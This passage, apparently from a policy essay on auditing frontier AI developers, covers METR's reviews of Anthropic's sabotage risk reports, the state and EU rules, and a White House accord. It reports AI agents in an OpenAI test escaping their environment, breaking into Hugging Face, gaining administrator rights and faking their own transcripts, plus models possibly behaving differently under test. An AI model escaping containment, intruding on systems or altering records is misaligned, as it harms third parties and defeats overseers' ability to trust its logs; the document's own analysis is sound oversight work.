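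Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for the two highest levels assume large investments soon. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

If each firm had a 0.9 chance of providing adequate evidence, as in the earlier example, an AAL-3 auditor would get it from all five firms, Anthropic and its four landlords, only 59 percent of the time. But auditors start looking for deliberate deception at AAL-3, and they could compare the landlords' records with Anthropic's. Integration therefore makes a high-level audit easier to complete, but its result is harder to trust because the auditor has fewer outside records to check it against.

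The proposal covers companies that develop frontier models or greatly extend them, with a focus on models whose weights are unpublished. It excludes companies that only host or resell someone else's model. Brundage and colleagues argue that improvements by the developer benefit everyone who builds on the model, and that an audit of a downstream firm is fully credible only if the model has also been audited. They accept that downstream firms need their own checks. Until those exist, an audit of Anthropic could go well even if nobody had tested AWS's monitoring of Claude.

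### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR conducted the earliest audits. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is probably the review that Brundage and colleagues count among the first at AAL-1. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report.

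METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes the process for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic shared an unredacted report on 11 February and answered more than two dozen questions. METR sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, though it found several of Anthropic's arguments weak. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of the model's ability to work alone, and METR did not think the survey would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR also worried that the model might recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR (2026) wrote in its summary that it was more confident because the public had already been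 using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Anthropic shared some of the evidence with METR only in private. It disclosed that an automated scan for incentives to seek power had failed to run on 4 percent of its training exercises. Staff had checked those exercises by hand. Anthropic also admitted to flaws in an experiment on whether the model could secretly complete harmful tasks. The flaws probably made the model look more capable than it was, but they made METR slightly more suspicious of the report's other experiments.

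METR got all its non-public evidence from Anthropic and listed none from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. But part of the safety case depends on what customers do with Claude. Anthropic had considered whether Claude could sabotage research at other AI developers, and METR noted that the argument would be much weaker if another major developer used Claude at scale with looser safeguards. Microsoft develops its own models, and its employees were evidently using Claude Fable 5 by June. An auditor could not tell from Anthropic's records what such a developer did with Claude on Bedrock.

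Anthropic could have vetoed the review but didn't, and METR rephrased only one minor point to protect confidential information. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did a shorter review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under a similar veto. They based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic redacted nothing.

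METR got much deeper access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. This time, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether they mattered. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

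The same work led to a disagreement that outsiders cannot easily settle. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In February, the redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions. By November, readers had to trust METR far more, because it could publish less of the important material even though it had seen more. METR's access in November was closer to AAL-2, but the assessment covered one subject rather than the whole company.

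### Whose records confirmed the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own monitoring and had its own log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. It published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible.

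OpenAI announced five days later that the agents were its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the two companies' first accounts differed on how the agents got in. It was also unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's work. Hugging Face could prove from its log that a break-in had happened, but identifying whose agents had done it required OpenAI's records.

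OpenAI then invited in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI. They published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report (Fortune, 2026).

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, one of which OpenAI added. The investigators did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30.

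The evidence came from OpenAI, which first gave METR about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched more broadly for agents that had used a shared message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts. METR could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself. It also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

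To look for missing transcripts, METR picked 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. It estimated that the agents in its set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. This test was useful, but it compared one set of OpenAI's records with another. Hugging Face's log would be a more independent check on the actions it recorded.

METR also had to consider whether the agents had changed the records. The agents had researched ways to fake their own transcripts, and METR found faked entries, all small and obvious, in about 7 percent of the transcripts. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator rights on the machines that held the message board, and OpenAI copied the board a day later. METR thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board significantly but couldn't rule it out. Even an honest developer might therefore give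 an auditor records that its own AI had changed.

| Question | Records that answer it | Who held them |
|---|---|---|
| Did someone break into Hugging Face? | Log of the intruder's actions | Hugging Face |
| Whose agents were they? | Records of the test | OpenAI |
| How did the agents work together? | More than 70,000 messages and files | OpenAI, which gave METR a copy |
| Why did they do it? | Transcripts of their reasoning | OpenAI, which gave METR copies |
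| What did agents do inside OpenAI's systems? | OpenAI's internal logs | OpenAI |

METR did not investigate the last question, so outsiders mostly have OpenAI's account of it. OpenAI asked advisers to help validate that account, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the security firm CrowdStrike among them. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's systems, no other company would have had a log to publish.

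The transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI to read them. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the OpenAI models involved in the incident, and acknowledged that the model might have misled it. In one case, the model described an agent's change to Hugging Face's code but did not make clear that the change was malicious. METR thought people alone could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available. An auditor with more time could repeat part of the analysis with another developer's model.

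METR also acknowledged that, while negotiating the wording with OpenAI, its staff worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but any auditor who needs a company's invitation will face this pressure.

OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the incident, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to produce records that METR could only request.

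### Models that no customer sees

The main model in the Hugging Face incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Customers could not have tested it, and no reseller had a copy.

Companies often use models internally with fewer safeguards than their public products have. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI, who warned that models inside the labs may not have gone through much safety testing. Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish represent how they use their models. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during a test that led to a break-in. Anthropic said its models had been running without the usual monitoring when they hacked three companies during tests.

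Testers can legitimately turn off a model's safeguards to learn what it could do at worst, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to do the same. The auditor would then need to check whether the company has isolated the model well enough to run that test safely. This would require the test environment's settings and records of which systems the model reached, which a test of the public product doesn't provide.

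Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI volunteered for the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR could use the companies' most capable internal models and see non-public information about how staff used them. METR concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. SpaceX did not take part, and a voluntary study cannot show whether companies that stay out have worse problems.

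Integration matters less here than in most other checks. A cloud provider's records might show that a developer used more computing than its public products required, but an auditor needs the developer's own records or its employees to learn what an internal model was doing. Duball mentions emails that The New York Times saw, in which OpenAI executives called for faster model testing in the months before the break-in. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security.

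### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in some reports) signed a voluntary safety agreement with US President Donald Trump. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", while Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, calls it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second name is more reliable because Stan traces it to the text that Trump posted.

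The one-page accord asks companies to monitor their models' abilities and alignment and to give oversight staff enough authority to stop models hacking into other systems. It also asks for outside assessments and an independent board committee to review progress. It set no deadlines at first, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance.

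A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since the accord sets no date for the auditor to finish. The listed commitments also set no minimum level of access, so a few weeks of API tests might satisfy them. Each company will hire its own auditor, the arrangement that gave Gujarat's auditors a reason to report false readings. It is also unclear whether METR's reviews would count, since METR does not accept payment for them.

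Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the lunch at which the others agreed on the text. Both companies sell Claude and OpenAI's models and run many of the machines those models use. Google and SpaceX, which also rent computing capacity to Anthropic, did sign. But none of the listed commitments requires a signatory to open its records to another company's auditor.

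The accord has no penalties. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, report that Trump called it "morally binding" and argued that the companies will police each other because their businesses are at stake. Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures but seldom see each other's internal models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who drafted the text, defended it as a start that the whole industry could accept. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

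Brundage and colleagues partly support both sides. They favour private auditors because governments struggle to hire enough experts and keep up with new models, but they also want public authorities to set minimum standards, supervise auditors and punish negligent ones. The accord provides for private auditors but not for any of this public supervision.

### What California, New York and the EU require

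California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new frontier model, and normally tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so the law covers models that customers never see. It protects employees who report serious dangers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

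SB 53 does not require an audit. The developer has to explain how it uses outside assessors, but it chooses them and decides what they see. The law's threshold of 10^26 operations may also miss important models. If most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, as Sam McCandlish disclosed, Anthropic would not have to publish reports on them under SB 53.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's law. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

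The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further on outside testing. Developers who sign its safety chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, report to the AI Office and use independent external evaluators. They can skip the external evaluation if, for example, they show that the model is similar to one already found safe. The Code is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they meet the AI Act's binding duties. Microsoft and Amazon signed it, while Meta refused.

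Brundage and colleagues compared the risks that these rules cover. All three fully cover information security. The EU Code also fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour, which the state laws cover partly. The Code partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence, which the state laws do not cover.

| | Whom it covers | Outside auditor or evaluator | Duties for hosts as such | Penalties |
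|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six signatories | Each hires one by 31 December 2026 | None reported | None |
| SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, mainly large ones | Not required | None | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Large developers | Not required | None | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU Code | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Usually required for the model | None | Fines under the AI Act, not the Code |

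The accord therefore asks for something that the state laws do not, but it has no means of enforcement. None of the four sets duties for a company just because it hosts someone else's model. Amazon has duties for models it develops, but not for monitoring Claude on Bedrock. A small host that serves an unchanged copy of Kimi has no duties, though under EU rules a firm that modifies a model heavily enough can become its provider. DORA applies to hosts in the EU, but only through their financial customers.

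In 2024, the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model. The bill would also have required developers to hire independent auditors every year. Technology companies and some researchers objected that it could discourage innovation and the publication of model weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it focused on the size of models and not on how people used them.

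Developers' duties can still affect their suppliers indirectly. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover the security of unreleased model weights, wherever the developers store them. If Anthropic keeps such weights on Amazon's machines, it needs enough information from Amazon to describe truthfully how the weights are protected.
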